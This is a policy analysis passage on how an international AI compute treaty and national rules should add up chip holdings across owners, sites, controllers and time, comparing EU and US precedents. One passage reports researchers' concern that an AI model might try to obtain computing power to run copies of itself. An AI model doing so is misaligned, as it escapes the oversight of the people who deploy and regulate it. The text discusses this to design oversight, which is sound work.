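The United States passed a law of this kind, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021. From January 2024, it required many small companies to tell FinCEN, which also collects the cash reports, who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still had to report, and they no longer had to include American owners.

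A compute authority therefore couldn't rely on this register to find out whether the same person was behind ten American companies. The law had never covered most large companies, so the change matters mainly for small companies and shells, which are the obvious choice for splitting compute between owners. The treaty would need its own duty to identify controllers, including those of companies below the declaration threshold. Otherwise one person could control ten companies with 16 H100-equivalents each, and none of them would have to report its compute or who controlled it.

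### All of the chips or a share of them

Once a law links an owner to a company, it must also specify how much of the company's total counts toward the owner's. It can count all of it (whole attribution) or a share equal to the owner's stake (pro rata attribution).

Suppose holders must declare any total above 16 H100-equivalents. A firm has 10 of its own and a stake in a venture that has 12. It has no special contracts or veto rights, and if its stake is 50%, a single partner holds the other half. The table shows the firm's total under each method.

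| Firm's stake in the venture | EU merger method | US merger method | US futures method, without exemptions | Pro rata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 22 | 11.2 |
| 49.9% | 10 | 10 | 22 | 15.99 |
| 50% | 16 | 22 | 22 | 16 |
| 60% | 22 | 22 | 22 | 17.2 |

The EU figure at 50% comes from a special rule for joint ventures. The Commission normally counts all of a subsidiary's turnover, even if the parent owns only 60%, but it divides a jointly controlled venture's turnover equally among the companies that control it, whatever their stakes.

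The argument for pro rata attribution is that it counts all compute exactly once. If two firms own 60% and 40% of the venture, they count 7.2 and 4.8 H100-equivalents, which add up to the venture's actual 12. Owners also have no ownership cutoff to stay just below, because a slightly smaller stake reduces an owner's total only slightly.

A pro rata rule can understate how much compute a majority owner controls, because that owner can usually direct all of a venture's chips. If a parent owns 60% of each of four subsidiaries with 6 H100-equivalents apiece, it can direct all 24, but the rule would credit it with 14.4 and require no declaration. An owner could also reduce its total without giving up any control by selling non-voting shares.

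Pro rata attribution also burdens owners who control none of the compute. A pension fund with 2% of a company that has 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to declare 2,000. Drafters could exclude small stakes, but that would reintroduce a percentage threshold that owners could stay below. Owners' totals would also change whenever shares changed hands.

Whole attribution avoids these problems but counts some chips twice. If two firms each have 10 H100-equivalents and own equal shares of the venture, the American method attributes 22 to each firm, for a total of 44, although only 32 exist. The double counting is deliberate. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a joint venture with two equal owners buys another company, and both owners count as buyers.

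Double counting does little harm when the total only determines who has to file. It would matter if an authority added up the declarations to estimate a country's compute, but the authority could avoid this by listing each chip once, by serial number, with both owners named. Dividing the venture equally, as in the EU, removes the double counting but gives each firm 16. Neither firm would have to declare, nor would the venture with its 12, so all 32 would stay off the register. Attributing the whole venture to each owner is therefore the better choice for compute.

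### Fixed percentages and judgement

A fixed percentage is easy to apply because a company can usually work out its own position from a list of shareholders, and two governments looking at the same list should reach the same answer. The European Commission similarly says it uses narrower tests to add up turnover than to identify control because counting rules must be precise enough for anyone to check readily whether it has jurisdiction.

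An investor can avoid a majority-ownership test by holding 49.9% and getting the remaining influence from a friendly shareholder, a large loan or a supply contract. The EU's additional tests for votes, board seats and management rights make this harder. The Commission will also count a minority owner's subsidiary if the evidence clearly shows that the owner can in fact cast more than half the votes or appoint more than half the board. The turnover calculation still leaves out influence that comes only from economic dependence, although such influence can amount to control under Article 3(2).

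Drafters could lower the percentage instead. At 10%, as in futures law, the 49.9% holding would no longer avoid the rule, but many passive investors would have to file or claim an exemption. Someone could still avoid the percentage test by holding 9.9%, though getting control with such a small stake is much harder. Futures law also covers a holder below 10% who controls the trading.

Judging control case by case is the most accurate method if the authority has good evidence. The US government does this when it reviews foreign investments for security risks. The Code of Federal Regulations lists some protections for minority shareholders that don't amount to control, such as a power to block changes to the rights of their own class of shares, and officials consider any others individually. This works tolerably for one government reviewing individual deals. Under a treaty, dozens of governments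 would judge control separately, and each would have a reason to be lenient towards its own companies. Owners also couldn't be sure in advance whether they had to declare.

The precedents suggest using all three methods, each for a different size of stake. An owner with half or more of a company would always count the company's chips as its own. An owner with between 10% and 50% would count them unless a senior officer certified that it had no power to direct them, as in futures law. Below 10%, an owner would count them only if the authority showed that the owner had control and notified the owner in writing. An owner with 49.9% would therefore have to declare the chips or have an officer certify that it could not direct them, and a false certification would be much easier to punish than a shareholding chosen to stay below 50%.

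Investors would object to the number of certificates, as they did in futures law. The burden should be smaller here because few companies own AI chips, whereas a large fund may have stakes in many companies that trade futures. The certificate also wouldn't help with a customer who owns no shares in a data centre but rents all its chips. The clause needs a separate test for that case, based on who directs the hardware, with no minimum shareholding.

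## How compute rules written so far join sites together

Drafters have defined a cluster of AI chips in very different ways. Three texts that cover most of the range set thresholds equivalent to about 101,000 H100s (a 2023 US executive order), about 16 (the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues) and about 758 (a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026). The texts also differ on what joins chips together and who must act when the total exceeds the threshold.

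### Executive Order 14110 and the single data centre

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports had to cover where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. Until the department wrote its own definition, a set of machines counted as a cluster if it met three conditions:

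- all the machines were in a single data centre;
- networking of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them;
- together they could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

That speed equals about 101,000 H100s, counting 16-bit operations. But the order didn't specify a bit length, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so counting those would lower the threshold to about 51,000 chips. A clause written in H100-equivalents or TPP avoids this ambiguity.

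The order also required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. A cluster at the hardware threshold would finish a run of that size in 29 days at 40% utilisation, so the two thresholds were reasonably consistent.

The machines only had to be "transitively" connected. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the cluster even though A and C have no direct link. This is the daisy chaining that EPA rejected for oil wells, but a compute rule almost has to allow it, because machines in a large data centre connect to each other through switches. The order could allow chains of any length because no chain could extend beyond the data centre.

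That boundary was also the definition's main weakness. A firm with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres, joined by a fast fibre link, would have 120,000 working together and no cluster to report. The same would be true of a firm with 600,000 across ten such data centres. Kryś and colleagues found that developers have already trained leading models by combining data centres, so a rule that doesn't cover this ordinary practice will miss honest firms as well as evasive ones.

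Chips also had to meet all three conditions to be counted. A hall with 120,000 H100s on a slower network wasn't a cluster under the order, although its owner could replace the network equipment much faster than anyone could build another hall.

The single-building rule was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now because training across long distances was harder and the threshold of 101,000 H100s targeted a few very large, deliberately built installations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there is little evidence of how owners would have responded to the definition.

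### Three ways to join a cluster in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025 and have since revised it. They call hardware above the limit a "covered chip cluster", which originally meant a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by a link of more than 25 Gbit/s, or are networked to work together. Any one of these is enough, whereas the executive order required both a shared building and a fast network.

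The rule on shared location applies however the owner has wired the chips, because someone can connect two racks in the same room within hours of an inspection that found them unconnected. It also applies regardless of who owns the chips, so it covers a hall in which ten companies own sixteen chips each.

The 25 Gbit/s rule covers chips at different sites that could easily cooperate, whether or not they do now. An inspector can check whether the rule applies from the network equipment and the contract for the line, without seeing what the chips are running. A 20-gigabyte model crosses the link in about 6 seconds at 25 Gbit/s, compared with 160 seconds at 1 Gbit/s.

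The rule on chips networked to work together has no minimum speed, so two sites training one model over a slow connection still count as one cluster. But an inspector has to find out what the chips are doing, which is the kind of inquiry EPA called "highly subjective" in 1980. Having both rules limits this problem, because the authority needs evidence about the sites' work only when the link between them is 25 Gbit/s or slower.

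Common control is not a ground for joining sites under any of the three rules. Suppose a company has 16 H100-equivalents in each of ten towns, with ordinary internet connections, and each site does separate work. The company holds 160 in total, but they count as ten small clusters, none of them covered. If the company later sets the sites to work on one model, they become a covered cluster only then, too late for an authority that wanted to know about them beforehand.

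The 25 Gbit/s rule can also join sites that should be counted separately. Two unrelated laboratories with 10 H100-equivalents each might be on the same fast research network, and the rule would then count them together as having 20, even if neither knew about the other's chips. The draft places its duties on governments, so in principle the government would have to notice the pair. A clause that placed the duty on the laboratories would need to excuse them until someone told them that their chips were counted together.

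Counting too much also does more harm under this draft than under a simple duty to declare, because the agreement would prohibit covered clusters outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips there, at least until developers produce tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips. A small laboratory that could tolerate an extra form might find these requirements unbearable. Drafters who want only a declaration can use broader joining rules than these, and Scher and colleagues could reasonably have chosen narrower ones.

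### Why the draft also counts memory

A second limit, added in April 2026, is 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. A cluster is covered if it exceeds either limit. Sixteen H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, have exactly 1,280 gigabytes, so the change makes no difference to an owner who has only H100s.

It makes a large difference for chips with more memory relative to their speed. If a chip had the H100's memory but a quarter of its speed, an owner could have 64 of them before exceeding 16 H100-equivalents. Together they would have 5,120 gigabytes of memory, four times as much as 16 H100s.

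Memory matters because sites that exchange data only occasionally normally each keep their own copy of the model. A site's memory therefore determines how large the model can be, while its speed determines how long the work takes. Training needs much more memory than the finished model does, since the chips also have to store the corrections they are making to each parameter. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes could train a model of about 80 billion parameters. The original limit slowed a small site down but put no comparable limit on the size of its model.

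By the paper's estimate, the memory limit nearly doubles an evader's costs and requires five times as many sites. The increase in sites probably matters more. Doubling the cost might deter a company but would hardly trouble a government, whereas every additional site needs premises, electricity and people who know about it. If an authority had a 5% chance of finding each site independently, it would have a 40% chance of finding at least one of ten sites and a 92% chance of finding at least one of fifty. Real sites aren't independent, because finding one may lead to the rest, but that would also help the authority.

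Both estimates depend on how people trained models in 2026. If a new method needs less memory at each site, the limit will be less effective unless the authority lowers it.

The memory limit is easy to check because manufacturers build the memory into the chip's package and publish the amount, so an inspector who has counted the chips can work out the total. But the limit also covers more owners who aren't trying to evade the rules. A laboratory with two eight-chip servers of H100s stays just within both limits. The H200, a later NVIDIA chip, has the same speed but 141 gigabytes of memory. If the laboratory had two eight-chip servers of H200s instead, its capacity would still be 16 H100-equivalents, but its 2,256 gigabytes of memory would make the servers a covered cluster. It would have to move them into a monitored facility or give some of them up. As newer chips come with more memory,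 more owners will reach the memory limit first, and the familiar figure of 16 H100-equivalents will be a misleading guide to what they may keep.

### The US remote-access rule

The American rule of November 2026, which concerns rented chips, is the only one of the three in force. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network wasn't subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in a third country could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that would have needed a licence to import them. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies getting around the chip restrictions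 this way.

The rule, section 744.24 of the export regulations, controls the chips and still doesn't treat renting as an export. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to certain customers. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. Unlike the suspended 50% rule, this test doesn't add up owners' percentages.

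An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, so 758 of them stay just below the threshold and 759 exceed it. This threshold is 47 times the draft treaty's and less than a hundredth of the executive order's. At 40% utilisation, 759 H100s would take less than six weeks to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which the draft treaty bans training.

In the rule's official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the control by the risk that someone could use such computing power to train or run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The Bureau will consider licence applications case by case.

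### Linked data centres

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describe these as sites that operate as one because a network lets them share resources, send each job to whichever site has room, and replicate data. If a provider gives Chinese customers access to 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is 1,000 and the rule applies, although neither site would reach the threshold alone.

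This goes well beyond the executive order and, unlike the draft treaty, doesn't require choosing a network speed, so it should last longer as networks and training methods change. It also has a sensible limit, because an ordinary internet connection doesn't make two data centres a unified whole.

However, a test based on how sites operate is harder to apply to borderline cases. The description joins its three functions with "and", so on a strict reading, sites that balance workloads but don't replicate data aren't linked. Cloud providers often do all three, since they want a customer's work to continue when one site fails. Two sites that train a single model and exchange their results every few hours fit the description less well. They share a task, and their copies of the model become the same at each exchange, but one could argue that they don't balance workloads. Anyone borrowing the definition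 for a compute treaty should make any one of the functions sufficient and explicitly mention joint training.

A treaty clause should also specify whether sites count as linked whenever they could work together or only while they are doing so. A provider can switch workload balancing on and off in software, so if only current operation mattered, whether two sites counted as one cluster might change from day to day.

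The rule also does not solve the two-bank problem from cash reporting. A company that rents 500 H100s from each of two unconnected providers has 1,000 in total, but each provider sees only 500 and the two data centres are not linked.

### Which compute goes into the total

The American rule counts only the compute provided to the listed customers, regardless of the data centre's size. A provider with 50,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Chinese companies is below the threshold. This is reasonable for an export control, but the provider has to know which customers can use which chips.

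That is difficult when customers share a pool. Suppose two linked sites have 10,000 H100s between them, any customer's job can run on any chip, and the Chinese customers typically use 400 at a time. The provider is under the threshold if it counts typical use, but far over it if it counts all the chips those customers could reach. Morrison Foerster advise providers with several sites to work out whether their data centres might count together, and to consider serving customers from the listed countries on separate compute. Physical separation would give the provider a definite number of chips to count. It would be a legitimate response to the rule as long as the separation was real, just as a factory may accept an enforceable cap on its emissions.

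A rule also needs to specify whether to add different customers' compute together. The opening of the Bureau of Industry and Security's text refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in others to compute for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s in one data centre, the total is 1,000 if the provider adds them up and 100 if it counts each firm separately. Adding them up protects better against one customer using several names, but it would also require a licence for a data centre with many small customers and no large one. A compromise would be to add up only customers with the same ultimate parent, which the provider has to identify anyway.

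A TPP threshold measures how fast the chips are but not how long a customer has them. A customer using 750 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation could perform more than 9 × 10^24 operations and stay below the threshold. Another customer who rented 1,000 H100s for a day would be above it but could perform only about 3 × 10^22 operations. A capacity threshold alone can't sort these two customers correctly.

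The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption spares many ordinary businesses, but it depends on what the chips are used for, which the user can change by loading different software. If a customer uses 600 H100s for recommendations and 300 for something else, the total is 900 or 300, depending on whether exempt use is counted. A compute declaration should count all 900 and let the owner describe what they are for.

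### Who has to act

The executive order required a report from whoever had the cluster. The US export rule instead places a duty on the supplier, which depends on what the supplier knows. Under US export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids learning the facts.

A supplier can need a licence even when its own shipment is small. If a data centre already provides 500 H100s to Chinese customers and a supplier knows that another 300 will go to the same use, the supplier needs a licence, because the data centre's total will be 800. If those 500 are at a second, linked site, the supplier also has to know about the link. It will need to ask its customer about network arrangements that chip sellers have had little reason to discuss and that the customer may not want to explain.

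The rule deals with part of this problem by continuing to apply after the chips are delivered. If a data centre starts serving listed customers above the threshold after it has received the chips, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, has to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made product doesn't avoid the rule, because the usual exception for products with little American content doesn't apply.

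The operator is the better party to rely on because it knows its own network and customers. A compute treaty can start with the operator and the controller and use the supplier's records as a check. It shouldn't make the duty to declare depend on knowledge as the export rule does, because an owner can know the total much more easily than a supplier can.

The new rules also apply to data centres that were already above the threshold. To continue, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or they "face future export restrictions". This avoids the kind of dispute over old and new thresholds that arose in San Antonio. The threat suits the industry because a data centre that can't buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds that it may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion. The United States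 can make this threat because of its position in the chip market, but most parties to a treaty couldn't.

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how the rule adds sites together as key issues to raise. The most useful comments would ask for worked examples like those the FTC publishes for merger control, especially for shared pools of chips and partly integrated sites.

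### The definitions side by side

| | Executive Order 14110 | Draft treaty | US remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | Proposal, revised April 2026 | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Threshold | 10^20 operations per second | More than 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Threshold in H100s | About 101,000 | 16 | 758 |
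| Compute counted | The whole cluster | The whole cluster | Compute provided to customers from listed countries |
| What joins chips | Same data centre and networking above 100 Gbit/s | Same place, a link above 25 Gbit/s, or networking to work together | Same data centre, or data centres that operate as a unified whole |
| Who is responsible | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | The state | The supplier, and later the data centre's owner or operator |
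| What the threshold triggers | A report | Placement in a monitored facility | A licence requirement |

Suppose one owner has two distant sites, each with 60% of the relevant threshold, and that, for the American rule, all the chips serve Chinese customers. All three definitions would leave the sites out if they have only a slow connection and do separate work. To include them, a clause would have to count chips by who controls them.

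| The two groups of chips | Executive Order 14110 | Draft treaty | US remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hall, different owners, no network between them | Separate | Together | Probably together |
| Different cities, link above 100 Gbit/s, separate work | Separate | Together | Probably separate |
| Different cities, slow link, training one model | Separate | Together | Arguable |
| Different cities, same owner, slow link, separate work | Separate | Separate | Separate |

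## Choosing to count by facility, owner or controller

The drafter of an aggregation rule has to choose whether to add up compute by building, by company or by whoever directs the chips. This choice can determine whether a large holder declares anything.

Suppose holders must declare any total above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and an invented company, P, has an interest in four sites.

- Site 1 has 700. P wholly owns the company that operates it.
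- Site 2, across the road, has 600. P owns 60% of its operator.
- Site 3, in another country, has 500 and belongs to a joint venture. P and one partner own half each.
- Site 4, in another town, has 900. A leasing firm owns the chips and a hosting company runs the building, but only P uses them.

The operators of sites 1 and 2 own their chips, and P decides what those chips run.

| Rule | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Highest total | Declaration? |
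|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fenced site separately | 700 | 600 | 500 | 900 | 900 | No |
| Adjacent sites under common control | 700 | 600 | Separate | Separate | 1,300 | Yes |
| Ownership above 50% | 700 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 1,300 | Yes |
| Ownership of 50% or more | 700 | 600 | 500 | 0 | 1,800 | Yes |
| Pro rata ownership | 700 | 360 | 250 | 0 | 1,310 | Yes |
| Control of use | 700 | 600 | 0 | 900 | 2,200 | Yes |
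| Control of use, counting joint control in full | 700 | 600 | 500 | 900 | 2,700 | Yes |

Three of the totals are close to 1,300 only by coincidence. If site 2 were a few miles away, it would count separately under the adjacency rule and P would have nothing to declare. If P reduced its stake in site 2's operator to 49% but still directed the chips, its total under the majority rule would fall to 700, again below the threshold. The pro rata total would fall only to 1,244, and the totals for control of use wouldn't change.

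### Counting by facility

The main advantage of counting by facility is that an inspector can visit the place, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the declaration. The total also doesn't change when somebody sells shares. Most facilities have an electricity meter, which gives a rough check. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that an inspector can't tell from power use alone whether a facility is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

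Large facilities are also visible from outside, but this doesn't help at a threshold of 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. By the same conversion, P's largest site would draw less than one megawatt. An inspector could easily check the site, but would first need its address.

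Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two would make cloud providers verify who their customers are.

Counting each fenced site separately misses all 2,700 of P's H100-equivalents. Counting adjacent sites together includes the 1,300 at sites 1 and 2 but misses the other 1,400. Facility counting can also burden people who pose little risk. A landlord with ten unrelated tenants, each with 150 H100-equivalents, would have to declare 1,500, although none of the tenants could use the others' chips.

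### Counting by owner

An inspector can check an owner's total against purchase records, company accounts and lists of shareholders. This evidence already covers more chips than the search for buildings does. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has identified facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but has traced 78% (15.7 million) to the companies that own them. The comparison somewhat understates how many chips a search for facilities could find, because Epoch looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is.

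Ownership of the largest holdings is also concentrated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, even across several locations. A government could therefore follow these companies' chip purchases wherever they install the chips. A threshold of 1,000 would cover many more owners. At the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, which many companies and some universities could afford.

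The weakness of the ownership rules is that they miss rented compute. None of them counts Site 4, P's largest source of compute, towards P's total. The firm that leases the site to P owns 900 and doesn't have to declare unless it owns more elsewhere. If it leased another 200 to a different customer, it would have to declare 1,100 without necessarily knowing what any of the 1,100 were being used for.

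### Counting by controller

Training a large model requires the ability to run many chips on the same job, and counting chips by controller measures that ability most directly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. At 40% utilisation, P would need about 325 days to reach that figure using only site 4, 225 days using only the 1,300 chips at sites 1 and 2, and 133 days using all 2,200 chips that it directs. Losses from coordinating distant sites would lengthen the last figure somewhat.

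The total is also less affected by changes in training methods. Transformer reported that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by having its attempts scored, needs fewer exchanges between chips than earlier stages of training. Companies might then not need the large buildings and new fibre routes that make training across several sites conspicuous. A rule based on buildings or cables would cover less of the compute, while P's total would stay the same. However, inspectors would also lose some of the physical evidence they could use to check that total.

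For rented chips, much of the evidence is in the provider's billing system. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that providers record which machines each customer has and for how long, which is enough to estimate the operations performed. Providers also measure data going in and out, which can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in the same job. They can do this without reading the customer's code or data.

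Ansari rates these records as usable now, but each provider's records cover only its own customers, not computers that companies run for themselves. The hosting company at site 4 could probably confirm that P is the only user. At sites 1 and 2, the inspector would have to rely on P's own logs and staff interviews.

Governance researchers have become firmer about including such in-house computing. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, left the question open but thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to record their internal use. Five months later, Heim and colleagues wrote that an AI company shouldn't escape the rules by labelling its use as internal. The later position is right for an aggregation rule, because otherwise P could leave out 1,300 of its 2,200.

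### Clouds, tenants, leases and universities

Counting by control of use gives the highest totals for P, but it works poorly in other cases if it counts only the compute each user directs today. The table below compares the three units, treating each fenced site as a separate facility and the majority owner as the owner. All amounts are in H100-equivalents.

| Holding | Declared by facility | Declared by owner | Declared by current user |
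|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider renting 5,000 in one hall to 200 customers, 25 each | 5,000 | 5,000 | Nothing |
| Ten unrelated tenants with 150 each in one hall | 1,500 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Leasing firm with 500 at each of three customers | Nothing | 1,500 | Nothing |
| University with 200 in each of six buildings across a city, run by separate departments | Nothing | 1,200 | Nothing |
| Machine of 1,500 that five universities own equally and many research groups share | 1,500 | Nothing | Nothing |
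| Two companies with 700 each and equal shares in a venture with 500 | Nothing | Nothing, or 1,200 each if a 50% stake is enough | Nothing, or 1,200 each if joint control counts in full |

The most serious gap involves the cloud provider. None of its customers rents enough chips to have to declare them, but the provider could use all 5,000 for one job once the rentals ended. Heim and colleagues note that providers rent out some machines by the second or hour and reserve others for days or months, so the provider wouldn't have to wait long.

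A better test of control would therefore count chips towards anyone who directs them now or could start directing them within a few months. The cloud provider would declare 5,000 chips. A leasing firm whose customers have three-year leases would not count the leased chips until the leases were about to end, but it would count any unused chips in its own warehouse, which have no user and may not be in a data centre. The landlord with ten tenants would never count their chips, because it has no right to use them.

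The same test would apply to universities. If the central administration can reassign the six departments' machines, the university declares 1,200. If each department has an independent right to its machines, perhaps because a grant paid for them, the departments count separately and none has to declare. The body that allocates time on the shared machine would declare 1,500. The research groups would not have to file, which is sensible because a group with a few weeks' allocation can't take over the rest of the machine.

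Such a test is harder to apply than a count of the chips in a building. Two governments could disagree about whether an administration can in practice reassign a department's machines. This is a good reason to keep some record by facility too, so that officials know the chips exist even while they disagree about who controls them.

### Who should file

At site 4, the leasing firm knows which chips it supplied, the hosting company knows where they are, and P knows what they are running. Each should report what it knows, but only P should add the 900 to its total. Executive Order 14110 divided reporting somewhat similarly between firms with large clusters and developers with large training runs. Heim and colleagues criticised the order for not specifying how to verify developers' reports, and proposed checking them against the providers' records.

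When several parties share the work, each may assume that another has filed the declaration. The rule should therefore make the site's operator responsible for registering every chip there, whatever its contracts with the others say. If the operator can't name who directs some of the chips, it should have to count them toward its own total until it finds out. This gives the operator a strong reason to ask for written confirmation of who directs the chips before switching them on.

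The controller must also be a person or organisation that the authority can hold responsible. Egan and Heim raise the possibility that an AI model might try to obtain computing power, for instance to run copies of itself, and recommend checking that every customer is a genuine legal entity. Under a declaration rule, chips that an AI agent rents should count towards the total of whoever deployed the agent.

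Joint control still produces double counting. If P's partner in site 3 has 800 H100-equivalents of its own, P declares 2,700 and the partner declares 1,300. Their declarations total 4,000, but the two have only 3,500 between them. To estimate how much compute exists, the authority should add up the operators' registrations instead.

Site 3 also involves two governments. Its operator would register with the host country's government, while P would declare its total to its own. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for American cloud providers with customers in allied countries. The provider would report to the customer's government, which would pass some of the information to the US government. They expect privacy law to cause problems, since the European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sharing data with the United States. But those cases concerned personal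 data, and the law generally protects company information less strictly.

Separate reports are useful as a check only if the parties are independent. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider and a developer that belong to the same firm, or are close partners, have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". Their examples include Google, which builds data centres for its own AI, and Anthropic's partnership with Amazon. They recommend extra outside scrutiny in these cases and suggest a whistleblower scheme could help. An inspector with time for only one visit to P should therefore choose site 1 or 2, where every record comes from P's own group, over site 4, where P would need two other companies to cooperate in a false report.

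### What cloud providers and customers would have to do

Most proposals for cloud providers are modeled on the "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to verify who their clients are before serving them. Egan and Heim want the US government to require the same of companies that rent out large amounts of compute. Providers would keep records and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. In Ansari's description of the scheme, each provider would add up a customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, again without looking at the customer's data.

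*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes requiring providers to tie all use to a verified identity and refuse above-threshold compute to anyone unverified, with regulators inspecting the providers' records. Without identification, nobody could add up one customer's rentals. The rule does not seem excessive, even though the treaty only requires a declaration, because customers would only have to identify themselves.

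The US Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule of November 2026 already requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A compute treaty would need to extend these checks to large customers from every country.

A provider that verifies its customers' identities still doesn't know how much compute they rent from other providers. If a company rents 400 H100-equivalents from each of three providers, each sees only its own 400, not the total of 1,200. Heim and colleagues propose that providers share information in a way that protects customers' privacy. But competitors that exchange customer lists could break antitrust law, and Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what the law allows.

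It would be simpler for each provider to report large customers to the authority, which could add up the 1,200 itself. Providers wouldn't have to tell each other anything. The customer should still have the main duty to declare, because it knows its own total and may have chips that no provider knows about.

### A low threshold for sites and a higher one for controllers

A drafter can combine counting units. A layered rule could require the operator to register every site above 100 H100-equivalents, and require every controller whose worldwide total exceeds 1,000 to declare that total. The registration would list the chips, their owner and any user with more than 100. The controller's total would include chips at sites too small to register.

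The November export rule also combines place with ownership, but for a different purpose. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers diversion more likely there. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain reporting conditions.

Under the layered rule, all four of P's sites would appear in the register, and P would declare 2,700. If P declared only the 1,300 at sites 1 and 2, the hosting company's registration of site 4 would contradict that declaration. The authority could work out P's total before P filed anything.

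The low threshold also makes splitting harder. If only sites above 1,000 had to declare, someone with 1,100 could avoid declaring by using two sites. Under the layered rule, they would need at least eleven sites to stay off the register, and would still be breaking the law by not declaring the total. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that providers' information on compute below the reporting threshold could help identify customers who split their work between providers.

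Registration would add paperwork for operators who will never approach 1,000. A hundred H100s cost about $3 million at 2025 prices, so few hobbyists or small firms would have to register, but some university laboratories would. Operators should therefore have to report only facts they already have. Routine inspections could start at a higher level, as they do for most chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

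The layered rule is weakest for controllers with many tiny sites. If P kept its 2,700 at 27 sites of 100 each, it would still have to declare them, but the authority would have no registrations to check the declaration against. The authority would need another source, such as the registry of chip sales and transfers that Heim and colleagues suggest for checking cloud providers.

Some governments will also object to the register itself. A list of thousands of sites, with their chips and main users, would be valuable to thieves, business rivals and foreign armed forces. Each government could keep the names and addresses and send the international body only the quantities, but the body then couldn't tell that site 3 and the other three sites share a controller. If every government identified a given controller by the same code number, the body could add up the four sites without learning P's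 name, and then ask P's government whether P had declared them.

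## Adding up compute over time

Because a firm can also split its compute over time, a declaration threshold must specify the period over which compute is counted, as well as the place. Existing laws use periods ranging from one business day for American cash reports to two years for EU mergers. Hardware and training need separate rules, because a firm can no longer use chips it has sold, while a model keeps what it gained from earlier training.

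### Year-end, peak and rolling totals

Suppose holders must declare any total above 1,000 H100-equivalents. A hypothetical firm starts the year with 600 and adds or removes chips only on the first of the month.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
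| Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Held | 600 | 600 | 900 | 900 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 800 | 800 | 900 | 900 |

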